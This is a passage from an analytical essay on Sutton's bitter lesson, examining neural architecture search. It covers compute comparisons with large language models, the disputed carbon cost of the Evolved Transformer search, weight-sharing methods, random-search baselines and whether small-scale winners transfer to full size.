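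The methods he proposes work inside the learning agent. Amii's summary of his 2025 talk, *The OaK Architecture* (2025), includes the sentence "We need to meta-learn how to generalize." In one of his methods, the agent learns a separate step size for each weight. The step size determines how far a new example can move the weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so that a new example would not erase what the network had already learned.

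Another method, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights to a network as it trains. Sutton described it to Sequoia Capital as a form of "generate and test", in which ordinary training does the testing. This resembles a small architecture search, since a program generates new parts and tests whether they are useful. But this happens within one network, so testing a new part does not require a separate training run.

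The essay therefore did not recommend architecture search as Google practised it. But Sutton distrusted built-in knowledge because it does not improve as computation gets cheaper, and the same is true of hand-designed architectures. Clune's extension of the lesson was reasonable, though Sutton had not made it himself.

### Could any result count against the lesson?

Patel suggested to Sutton that the lesson might stop applying once there are millions of AIs doing research, because their numbers would grow as fast as computation. Sutton replied that the lesson was only an observation about one 70-year period and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". This position is modest, but it invites the objection that the lesson fits any outcome, because people can decide afterwards which methods were "general" and how long the "long run" was.

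Nielsen points out that when Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective, he could mean in five years, 20 or 100. Nielsen guesses that a program like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Someone choosing a method that year would have needed to know when the general one would become better. Nottingham writes in *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight".

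Large language models can be classified as evidence for or against the bitter lesson. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example, because they use enormous computation but depend on text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and he told Patel that this would be another instance of the lesson. If nothing overtakes them, their success can still count as a victory for computation. Architecture search is just as easy to reclassify. Clune presented it in 2019 as a method that would benefit from growing computation, and a defender of the lesson can now say that it always relied on human knowledge.

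Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, discuss the related claim that the abilities of AI models grow with computation, which they trace partly to Sutton's essay. They separate two versions of the claim. The weak version holds that a model's error on new data falls along a power-law curve as training compute increases. It would be refuted if the curve flattened out. The strong version adds that new abilities emerge unpredictably as the error falls. They argue that nothing can refute this addition because nobody specifies which abilities will appear or when.

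Sutton's lesson has the same weakness as the strong version, but one can make it more precise by naming two methods, a measure of success, and a range of computation, and then predicting which method will improve faster over that range. A prediction about architecture search would have to specify in advance which search spaces count as general.

### The comparison with Go

Defenders of the lesson can also point to the history of Go. Search gave Go programmers disappointing results for decades before it succeeded, so perhaps architecture search will also succeed once researchers find the one thing it lacks.

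A chess program can look several moves ahead and then judge the resulting position with a formula. Both steps were harder in Go. In *MoGo*, Gelly, Wang and colleagues estimated that Go has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with about 40 in chess. At those rates, there are 1.6 billion possible sequences of four moves in Go and 2.6 million in chess. No one could write a good formula for judging Go positions, either. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), even professional players could not say clearly what made a position good.

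Programmers responded by relying on human knowledge. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes programs that considered only a few moves and judged positions by territory, as people supposedly do. These programs discarded too many good moves. In 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's victory, the strongest Go programs were still only about 10 kyu, an intermediate amateur grade, and good amateurs could beat them even after giving them a nine-stone head start.

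The breakthrough that year came from search rather than learning. Some researchers had experimented with judging a position by playing many random games from it and counting the wins. Now they combined these games with a new kind of tree search, which plays more of them from the moves that have done well so far. By the time *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the method, programs were playing at the level of human masters, but *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) still rated them far below the best players.

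Learning improved search in Go further. Gelly and Silver (2011) used self-play to learn estimates of how good positions were, and used those estimates to guide the search. Deep networks later made such estimates much better, which helped AlphaGo beat the world's best players. But search had some success in Go even before learning was added, because random games provided a usable way to judge positions.

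This history gives some support to the disguised-knowledge reading, because the first big advance came when programmers replaced human judgement with random play. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) suggests why this helped. Once a program has enough computing power, its search produces better information than approximate rules can, and inaccurate rules then limit how much it gains from more computation.

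The comparison also shows that architecture search would need a quick test whose errors, including systematic ones, can be reduced with more computation. A random game of Go is quick, and the rules determine exactly who won. One game is weak evidence about a position, but the average of thousands is informative, and the tree search corrects many of the errors that come from random play. Repeating a proxy test, by contrast, removes only the errors due to chance. If one design works best in small networks and another in large ones, a thousand tests on small networks will make researchers more confident in the wrong design for large networks.

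Go programmers knew they lacked a reliable way to judge positions before anyone found one, so the appeal to Go is more than an excuse made up afterwards. Defenders of architecture search can be equally specific and say that it lacks a test that uses little compute and picks designs that also perform best at full size. If researchers develop such a test and their searches still lose to human designs, the comparison with Go will no longer support the defenders' case.

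### Observations that would separate the readings

| Observation | Next-step reading | Disguised-knowledge reading | Agents-only reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches among human-made parts stop improving, and human designs overtake them | Against the lesson | For the lesson | No bearing |
| Searches among elementary operations beat the best human design at full size, by a margin that grows with search compute | For the lesson | For the lesson | No bearing |
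| Those searches lose to human designs, even with ample computation and a cheap test that ranks designs correctly | Against the lesson | Against the lesson | No bearing |
| Agents with hand-coded knowledge of their domain stay ahead of general learners as computation grows | Against the lesson | Against the lesson | Against the lesson |

Most of the searches up to 2021 used human-made parts, and the next-step and disguised-knowledge readings lead to opposite conclusions about such searches. Primer, which used elementary instructions, is a partial exception, but its search started from copies of the transformer, and its largest test was well below full size.

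## Did the searches use more computation than the designs that beat them?

The early architecture searches used far more computation than Google needed to train the large 2017 transformer, but far less than companies used to train the language models that followed. Zoph and Le's search took 800 times as many GPU-days as the transformer's training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, using at least 24 times as much computation as Zoph and Le's search. The bitter lesson favours methods that use growing computation, so it matters which comparison one makes.

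### GPU-hours and GPU-days

Zoph and Le report training 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, but they do not say how long the search took. The usual figure of 28 days comes from the NASNet paper, which they both co-wrote. Two surveys, both titled *Neural Architecture Search*, give different figures. The 2019 survey gives three to four weeks, and the 2023 survey gives two. If two weeks is right, the search used half as much computation as the usual figure implies.

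Mislabeled units are a bigger problem. In a footnote, Zoph and colleagues multiply 800 GPUs by 28 days and call the result 22,400 GPU-hours, then report their own NASNet search, which used 500 GPUs for 4 days, as 2,000 GPU-hours. Both numbers are GPU-days, so the label is wrong by a factor of 24. A reader who trusts it will think the NASNet search would have taken one GPU 83 days, when it would have taken five and a half years. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) makes the same mistake with AmoebaNet, listing 3,150 GPU-hours for a search that used 450 GPUs for about seven days.

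Other papers get the conversion right. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) reports that NASNet used 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours. *SNAS* (2018) lists 1,800 GPU-days, which matches the upper figure. Sources differ between 450 and 500 GPUs because the NASNet paper gives one number in its appendix and the other in its main text.

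### Search compute and training compute

Zoph and Le's search ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. That is 800 times as much as the large transformer, which trained on 8 GPUs for 3.5 days, or 28 GPU-days. But the search divided its time among 12,800 candidates, an average of 1.75 GPU-days each, which is a sixteenth of what the transformer received. These figures compare only GPU time, not results, because the search designed networks to classify photographs and the transformer was trained to translate.

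GPU-days also hide the differences between chips. To compare runs on different hardware, one has to convert them to FLOP. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, measured how fast several chips actually ran. NVIDIA's P100 performed 6.7 trillion operations per second when training the large transformer. Zoph and Le used the K40, an older and slower chip, so the P100's speed gives an upper limit for their search:

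22,400 days × 86,400 seconds × 6.7 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

| Run | Chips and days | Chip-days | FLOP | Source and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's search, 12,800 candidates | 800 K40s, 28 days | 22,400 | at most 1.3 × 10²² | Time from Zoph and colleagues; P100 speed as upper limit |
| NASNet search, 20,000 candidates | 500 P100s, 4 days | 2,000 | about 1.2 × 10²¹ | Zoph and colleagues; same speed as for the transformer |
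| AmoebaNet, one search, 20,000 candidates | 450 K40s, 7 days | 3,150 | at most 1.8 × 10²¹ | Real and colleagues; P100 speed as upper limit |
| Evolved Transformer search, 15,000 candidates | 200 TPU v2s, 6.8 days | 1,360 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | Patterson and colleagues, measured speed |
| Large transformer, 2017 | 8 P100s, 3.5 days | 28 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | Patterson and colleagues, measured speed |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10,000 V100s, 14.8 days | 148,000 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Patterson and colleagues; OpenAI published the FLOP, the number of chips is assumed |
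| Llama-3.1-70B, 2024 | – | – | about 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens |

The Llama figure is based on the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Laboratories rarely publish enough information to make this estimate for their strongest models. Llama-3.1-70B was not the largest model in its family, so the leading models of 2026 have very probably used much more computation.

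The searches after Zoph and Le's used only a few hours on one chip for each candidate: about 2.4 hours for NASNet, 3.8 for AmoebaNet and 2.2 for the Evolved Transformer. GPT-3's training run used about 1.6 million times as much computation as the average candidate in the Evolved Transformer search.

Some of the searches used more computation than their rows show, because researchers ran them several times. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, and picked AmoebaNet-A from the five evolutionary runs. At 3,150 GPU-days each, the fifteen runs took 47,250 GPU-days, twice Zoph and Le's total. So and colleagues compared six versions of their search method, three times each, before the main search. Those trials took roughly eight times as many training steps as the search that found the Evolved Transformer. Even with all these runs included,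 each project used less than a tenth of GPT-3's computation.

### The disputed cost of the Evolved Transformer

The Evolved Transformer search became a standard example of excessive computation because of an estimate that was far too high. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) calculated that the search would emit 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. They started from the 979 million training steps that So and colleagues had reported. The large transformer had taken 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100s. At that speed, the search would take 274,120 hours on eight P100s, or about 2.2 million GPU-hours.

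The candidates, however, took much less computation to train than the large transformer. Patterson and colleagues explain that each one was based on the smaller version of the 2017 transformer, which reduces the computation per step by a factor of about 2.3. Each step also processed 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, which reduces it by another factor of eight. The estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high, and the search would have taken just under 120,000 hours on a single P100.

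Patterson and colleagues are better known for a larger correction, a factor of 88, to the estimate of emissions, which they put at 3.2 tonnes. That factor includes the effects of Google's more efficient data centre and its own AI chip, the TPU, which did the same work faster than a P100. Neither changes the number of operations, so the relevant factor here is 18.7.

The three people who ran the search also co-wrote the correction and had an interest in a lower figure, but their figure is easy to check. In 2019, So and colleagues had reported that one TPU completes 300,000 steps in 10 hours. At that rate, 979 million steps take 32,633 TPU-hours, which matches the correction exactly. Strubell and colleagues had listed nearly the same number, 32,623 TPU-hours, in a second row for the search in their own table. They estimated that this version cost $44,000 to $147,000 and that the GPU version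 cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million. They could calculate emissions, the figure the press reported, only for the GPU version, because Google had not published how much power its TPUs drew.

Newspapers added their own mistake by treating the computation used for the search as the computation needed to train one model. A search needs to run only once for a given kind of problem, and anyone can then use the result. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, and training Meena took 38 times as much computation as the search. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the Evolved Transformer cut the emissions from training Meena by 48.5 tonnes, 15 times the emissions from the search.

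The dispute hardly affects the comparison with GPT-3, because even the original estimate would come to about 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

### The trials behind a human design

The ratio of 800 to 1 is unfair to architecture search in that it counts every candidate in the search but only the final training run of the transformer. The transformer's designers must also have trained many versions that they did not keep. Patterson and colleagues note that papers rarely, if ever, report all the computation used to develop a model.

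Strubell and colleagues provide one of the few exceptions, from the logs of LISA, a language-analysis system that Strubell and others designed by hand in 2018. Over 172 days, LISA's designers ran 4,789 training jobs, many of them in small searches for good training settings, and used 9,998 GPU-days. That is five times as many as the NASNet search took, though on different chips. Training one LISA model takes only 120 GPU-hours, so development used about 2,000 times as much GPU time as a single model. The ratio between Zoph and Le's search and the transformer is smaller.

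One project is weak evidence of the usual ratio of development compute to the compute for a single training run, and nobody has published the figure for the transformer. But hand design clearly involves a good deal of search compute too. The ratio also has to fall as models grow. A team can train a five-day model thousands of times, but Patterson and colleagues point out that developers can't do many full runs of a model that takes a month to train. They suspect that such developers experiment on smaller tasks, as architecture searches do.

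### How weight sharing made search cheap

Architecture search took so much computation that most researchers working on it tried to reduce the amount. Pham and colleagues, whose team again included Zoph and Le, noticed that the earlier systems used most of their computation to train every candidate from scratch, then threw the trained weights away after measuring the candidate's accuracy. Their system, ENAS, keeps the weights and lets all candidates share them.

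ENAS begins with one large network that contains every option in the search space. A candidate is a path through this network, using some of its connections and ignoring the others. In the search for a recurrent cell, for example, the large network has 12 nodes and one weight matrix for each pair of nodes, or 66 matrices in all. About 10¹⁵ different cells can be made from these same matrices. The search for an image network works as follows:

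1. The controller picks a path at random, according to its current probabilities. The system trains the weights on that path with one batch of 128 photographs and leaves all other weights alone. It then picks a new path for the next batch, until it has gone through all 45,000 training photographs.
2. The system freezes the weights and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps. The controller proposes paths, and each path's reward is its accuracy on a batch of photographs kept out of the training. No candidate receives any training of its own before the system scores it.
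3. The system alternates between these two phases. At the end, it samples several paths, keeps the one that scores best on a single batch, and trains that design from scratch with new weights.

With this method, scoring a candidate takes one quick calculation instead of hours of training. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, which Pham and colleagues say is less than a thousandth of what NASNet needed. It is also about a fortieth of the GPU time used for the large transformer. The winning network misclassified 2.89% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 2.65% for NASNet. According to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019), weight sharing prevents any candidate from reaching its best performance during the search, so the scores may not rank candidates correctly.

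DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang proposed later in 2018, also uses one large network but does without the controller. It is an example of the gradient-based strategy, in which each layer computes a blend of all its available operations o₁, o₂ and so on:

output = p₁ · o₁(x) + p₂ · o₂(x) + …, where pᵢ = e^(αᵢ) / (e^(α₁) + e^(α₂) + …)

Each operation has an adjustable number α, and the formula turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Unlike Zoph and Le's system, DARTS can calculate how a slightly larger share for one operation would change the error, and adjust the α values accordingly. It alternates between training the weights on one set of photographs and the α values on another, then trains the chosen design from scratch.

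A DARTS search on CIFAR-10 takes a few GPU-days, and later versions take less. The method in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) is almost 10,000 times faster than the NASNet search. Some groups used part of the saved computation to make the test more realistic. *Scalable NAS with Factorizable Architectural Parameters* (2019), for example, searched directly on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, which took 19 hours on eight GPUs.

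Searches that used less computation were also applied to language. *AutoTrans* (2020) describes a search that found translation networks about as good as the Evolved Transformer, using a thousandth of the GPU time. But So and colleagues had considered ENAS and DARTS for the Evolved Transformer search and rejected both. The large shared network needed too much memory at the model sizes they wanted, and it was hard to start such a search from the transformer, a starting point they had found necessary for good results. They instead saved computation by giving longer training only to candidates that beat the average of earlier ones, which cut the search from 3.6 billion training steps to 979 million.

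### Was search at scale ever tried?

Zoph and Le's 2016 search on CIFAR-10 took about 22,400 GPU-days, while ENAS needed less than one in 2018. From 2017 to 2020, the computation used to train a leading language model rose almost 20,000-fold, from the large transformer to GPT-3. Architecture-search researchers tried to reduce computation, while language-model researchers relied on increasing it as the main way to improve their models.

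This fits Sutton's complaint that researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed. But researchers outside large companies had good reasons to work this way. Strubell and colleagues point out that they often could not get the hardware to test their ideas, and weight sharing let them work on architecture search with a single GPU. Google had the hardware. In September 2019, nine months after the Evolved Transformer search, it trained its language model T5 with 14 times as much computation as that search had used.

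Architecture searches used a lot of computation compared with training the models of their time, but little compared with what laboratories soon used for training. The Evolved Transformer search used 180 times as much computation as training the large transformer once. The search for Primer in 2021 tested about 25,000 candidates and may have used more computation than any earlier search, but its candidates were also small.

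The computation used to train GPT-3 would have been enough for 108 searches like the one that found the Evolved Transformer, covering 1.6 million candidates in total. It could also have fully trained about 19,500 candidates the size of the large 2017 transformer, making proxy tests unnecessary at that size, but each candidate would have received only a 20,000th of GPT-3's computation. For a search to exceed GPT-3's training computation by the same factor as Zoph and Le's search exceeded the transformer's, it would need about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 40 times the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B. None of the searches came near that scale, so their results cannot show what a search that large would find.

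## Why did testing more architectures bring so little?

Testing more architectures brought little, mainly because the candidates in the usual search spaces were about equally good and tests that used little compute often ranked them in the wrong order. Both problems became clear in 2019, when several groups compared well-known search programs with random choice.

### Search programs against random choice

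Early work on architecture search rarely compared its methods fairly with random search. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with one random architecture, and the DARTS paper compared DARTS with the best of 8 or 24. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much computation as DARTS on CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text on which a network predicts the next word.

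"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" tests two versions of random search. The first trains hundreds of random architectures for one epoch, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this until a few have had 300 epochs. The second trains one large network with shared weights, as ENAS does, but picks every path at random instead of using a controller. It then scores thousands of random designs with the shared weights and trains the best ones from scratch.

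| Method | Text: perplexity (search cost) | Photographs: error (search cost) |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 (2 GPU-days) | 2.78% (10 GPU-days) |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 (2 GPU-days) | 3.03% (9 GPU-days) |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 (1.25 GPU-days) | 2.85% (9.7 GPU-days) |
| Random baseline of the DARTS inventors | 59.4 (2 GPU-days) | 3.29% (4 GPU-days) |

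Random search's win on text is weak evidence, because repeating it with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) gave 56.5. On photographs, DARTS did better than all six repeats of random search, whose results ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, so its search method probably helped, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point. Human designs were also competitive. An LSTM with automatically tuned training settings reached 56.3 on the text, and another with a different output layer reached 54.4, better than any searched cell in the comparison.

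Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a weaker baseline. They ran each search program ten times and compared its choices with single random architectures, which involve no selection. On text, the random architectures had an average perplexity of 60.1. ENAS did slightly better (59.9), while DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0), a program that learns to predict how good a design will be, did worse. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, all three reached between 96.6% and 96.9% accuracy, compared with about 96.5% for random architectures. According to the researchers' statistical tests, the gains of ENAS and NAO on CIFAR-10 are unlikely to be luck, but they are less than half a percentage point.

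### Small differences between candidates

Random choice does well when nearly every candidate is good. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search programs with random choice on five collections of photographs. Each comparison used eight searched architectures and eight random ones from the same search space, all trained in the same way. The searched architectures were worse on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The program CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10, 0.69 percentage points, but lost to random choice on the other four collections. Most developers had tuned their programs on CIFAR-10, which may explain the difference.

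The way a network was trained mattered much more than its architecture. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS search space and trained them with several recipes. The most elaborate recipe, which used wider networks, longer training and altered copies of the photographs, raised accuracy by more than three points over the simplest one. With this recipe, the best of the eight reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result.

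They also trained 214 random architectures from this space in full. The average accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the best reached 97.56%. Picking the best of the 214 instead of one at random would therefore have gained about half a point on average. When Yang and colleagues replaced the available operations with deliberately worse ones, the average fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the quality seems to have come from the human-designed template into which the program inserts its choices.

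CIFAR-10 may exaggerate the problem, since accuracies near 97% leave little room for differences. In *NASTransfer* (2020), searches run directly on ImageNet reached 72.0% with DARTS and 63.6% with NAO, and a recipe with more training tricks lowered both scores. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared efficient search with random search on larger and harder search spaces, and found that efficient search did substantially better on some of them. A wider space can also contain better designs. In *AutoSpace* (2021), Zhou, Jin and colleagues had a program build the search space, guided by a cell already known to work well, and improved on EfficientNet-B0 by 0.7 points on ImageNet.

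### Wrong rankings from shared weights

Yu and colleagues tested whether the programs found the best designs available to them, using search spaces small enough to evaluate every design. One space contained 32 recurrent cells. The researchers ranked the cells once by training each ten times from scratch and again using shared weights. They compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average tau over ten runs was −0.004, and DARTS never picked any of the five best cells.

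Their other test used NAS-Bench-101, a public table listing the accuracy of 423,624 image networks. Here tau was 0.195, so shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then reran ENAS and NAO with the recorded accuracies instead of the shared-weight scores.

| Best result of ten searches | With shared weights | With recorded accuracies |
|---|---|---|
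| ENAS | 92.54%, rank 96,939 | 94.04%, rank 4,610 |
| NAO | 93.33%, rank 19,552 | 94.11%, rank 3,543 |
| Best network in the table | 95.06% | 95.06% |

The best of ten ENAS searches had a 7% chance of beating the best of ten random picks when networks were scored with shared weights, and a 90% chance when the scores were accurate. The search method therefore worked once it had reliable scores. This weakens the disguised-knowledge reading of the bitter lesson, which accounts for the failure of architecture search only if the searches had found the best networks in the spaces people gave them. ENAS and NAO did not, falling one to two and a half points short of the best network available.

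Better use of shared weights helps somewhat. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) reports that sharing weights did not consistently improve random search. In one setting, a run with shared weights had a 61% chance of beating a run without them in the same time. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann, 2021) traced part of the problem to poor training settings. With better settings, simple random search was competitive with the most elaborate methods.

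Short training can also rank architectures wrongly. When Li and Talwalkar trained four DARTS designs, the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs (7.51%) came last after 600. Four designs are too few to be conclusive, and *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) reports closer agreement. In two groups of 20 networks, the correlations between rankings after short and longer training were 0.73 and 0.90.

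Even full training does not give a stable ranking when candidates are this close. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, and the two rankings had a tau of only 0.48. When they changed the number of cells in another 32, the tau was 0.54. They treat this result as evidence that rankings depend on a network's depth, but a new seed alone changed the ranking at least as much.

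### The best of N candidates

A simple calculation illustrates how these two problems limit a search. Suppose that the true results of the candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that their scores in the proxy test have a correlation of ρ with the true results. A candidate that scores z standard deviations above average in the test will then, on average, be ρσz better than the average candidate at full size. If the search picks the highest score among N independent candidates,

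expected gain = ρ × σ × E(N)

where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.5 for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. It grows slowly because each further step above the average is much rarer than the last.

The formula fits the measurements on CIFAR-10 fairly well. With Yang and colleagues' σ of 0.23 points and a perfect test, the best of 214 candidates should beat the average by 0.64 points, and it actually did so by 0.53. A tau of 0.195 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3. If shared weights were that unreliable in the DARTS space too, picking the best of 1,000 candidates would gain about 0.2 points, close to the 0.3 that DARTS gained in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

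For a language model, the more useful measure is efficiency, or how little training compute a design needs to reach a given quality. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and that σ is 0.2 in the natural logarithm of efficiency, so a design one standard deviation above average is 1.22 times as efficient as the average design. Nobody has measured either value for language models, so the results are only an illustration.

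| Candidates | Efficiency compared with the average design | Saving on the final run | Most that one test may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.28 times | 22% | 1/450 of the final run |
| 1,000 | 1.38 times | 28% | 1/3,600 |
| 10,000 | 1.47 times | 32% | 1/31,000 |

The last column gives the break-even point. A search of 1,000 candidates saves 28% of the final run's compute, so it is worth running only if each test uses, on average, less than about 1/3,600 of that compute. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates saves only another 4%, so the 9,000 additional tests are worth running only if each uses, on average, less than about 1/210,000.

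Testing ten times as many candidate architectures raises efficiency by only 6%, whereas a laboratory that scales up training by the same factor gives its final model ten times the compute. On these assumptions, architecture search keeps improving with more computation, as the bitter lesson requires, but so slowly that almost any other use of the computation would be better.

Larger final runs make it easier to justify the compute spent on testing. Compared with GPT-3's training run, tests like those in the Evolved Transformer search would have used little enough compute even for 10,000 candidates. But a very small test probably has a lower ρ. The formula also measures the gain over the average candidate, while a useful search has to beat the best human design. If that design is two standard deviations above average, a search of 1,000 independent candidates with a ρ of 0.5 will usually lose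 to it, and matching it takes about 18,000. This would explain why So and colleagues' searches did worse than the transformer when they started from random designs.

The formula is least reliable for searches that build on earlier finds, because their candidates are not independent. Suppose a search runs ten rounds of 100 candidates, and each round starts from the previous winner. If every round offered the same spread of improvements, the gains would multiply, and the final design would be about 12 times as efficient as the average one, compared with 1.38 times for the best of 1,000 independent candidates. The larger figure is far too optimistic, since easy improvements run out, but it shows how an evolutionary search could do much better than picking the best of N. Such a search should also clearly beat the random-search baseline. Most programs in the 2019 comparisons did not, though ENAS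 and NAO did when they had accurate scores.

The normal distribution can also be a poor fit. The networks in NAS-Bench-101 have an average accuracy of 90.93% and a standard deviation of 5.84 points, so the formula would predict a best accuracy of about 118%. Search spaces often contain some very bad designs and many that are close to the best, so a large spread does not guarantee large gains.

### Do small winners still win at full size?

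For large models, ρ depends mostly on transfer across scale. An improvement may also fail to carry over to different software or another task, even at the same size. Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They kept the training settings fixed and, where they could, roughly matched each version to a 223-million-weight transformer in number of weights or operations. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

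The Evolved Transformer ended with a higher loss (the logarithm of perplexity) than the plain transformer, 1.863 compared with 1.838, and trained more slowly. On further tasks it did better at language understanding, much worse at summarising and about equally well at translation. Swish, the other well-known product of search, reached 1.847, so it did not improve on the plain transformer's ReLU either. SwiGLU, which combines Swish with gating, reached 1.789, one of the best results, but a gated layer without any activation function reached 1.798. Gating, which people invented, therefore accounts for most of SwiGLU's gain over the plain transformer.

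Fixed training settings may have put some of the changes at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, and improved it, but it still performed worse than the plain transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and the six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Most of the changes were human designs, so picking winners from small experiments and then finding that the gains disappear elsewhere is not a problem specific to architecture search.

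In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models with ten kinds of architecture, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion weights. They found that the best architecture changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer's results on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, show this clearly.

| Weights: transformer / Evolved Transformer | Loss: transformer / Evolved | SuperGLUE: transformer / Evolved |
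|---|---|---|
| 16 million / 19 million | 2.47 / 2.45 | 56.9 / 57.1 |
| 60 million / 79 million | 2.02 / 2.04 | 65.3 / 66.2 |
| 223 million / 218 million | 1.75 / 1.79 | 74.0 / 70.5 |
| 738 million / 1.0 billion | 1.61 / 1.62 | 78.3 / 77.1 |
| 2.9 billion / 2.2 billion | 1.49 / 1.55 | 81.5 / 78.3 |

The candidates in So and colleagues' search were roughly the size of the models in the second row. At larger sizes, the SuperGLUE result reverses and the plain transformer does better, even though the Evolved Transformer used more computation per example in the last two rows. Of all the architectures that Tay and colleagues tried, the plain transformer improved most with scale, although it was not the best at every size. A search that tests only small models can't select for improvement with scale.

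The most direct recent test also found little improvement. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes to a modern transformer with 1.2 billion weights. Most of the changes had been proposed since 2020. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Making 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold gives a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significant, so they used a stricter threshold. Only two changes passed it, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, and one of them later failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts.

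Zhao and colleagues also successfully trained seven promising changes and two clear failures at the larger size. All seven stayed above the baseline, and both failures stayed below it. But the seven changes' order at 1.2 billion weights did not predict their order at 3 billion, where the first and sixth swapped places. Seven results are too few for a firm conclusion, and since the larger baseline had only one training run, an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they were. Still, a test at 40% of the final size apparently separated good changes from bad ones but did not identify the best, which picking the best of N requires.

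One of the seven was squared ReLU, which came from the architecture search that produced Primer. It beat the SwiGLU baseline by 0.5 points at the smaller size and 0.9 at the larger one. Neither result is conclusive, but they are some evidence that a component found by search can keep its advantage as models grow.

A search can also misrank architectures because of the score it uses. One of the two failures replaced softmax, a step in attention, with a simpler function. Its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy on the benchmarks was 16 points lower. A search that scored candidates by loss or perplexity, as Primer's did, would have ranked it close to the baseline.

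Laboratories nevertheless use small experiments all the time, often successfully. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which results from small models, trained with a thousandth of the compute, accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights. But predicting how one design improves with size is easier than ranking a thousand designs that differ by a few percent. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reliance on small models contributed to disagreements between the two best-known studies of how language models scale. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that small models score no better than chance on some benchmarks, so those scores cannot be used to rank designs.

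More precise measurements of small models do not solve this problem. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives an example from training data rather than architecture. In models with 35 million weights, repeating the data 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times. In models with 80 million weights, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss.

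### The cost and accuracy of a test in chess

Chess programs get diminishing returns from search too. Looking one move further can require evaluating about 40 times as many positions. Search worked in chess partly because each test took almost no time. Deep Blue could evaluate about 200 million positions a second. By Li and Talwalkar's estimates, testing one architecture on CIFAR-10 took four GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 48 seconds with shared weights.

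Chess tests were also more accurate in an important respect. Deep Blue's formula for scoring a position was only approximate, but the program applied it to the exact position that a sequence of moves would produce. A proxy test measures only a small or briefly trained stand-in for the full network. By looking further ahead, a chess program could also reach positions that were easier to score, or even checkmate, where no estimate is needed.

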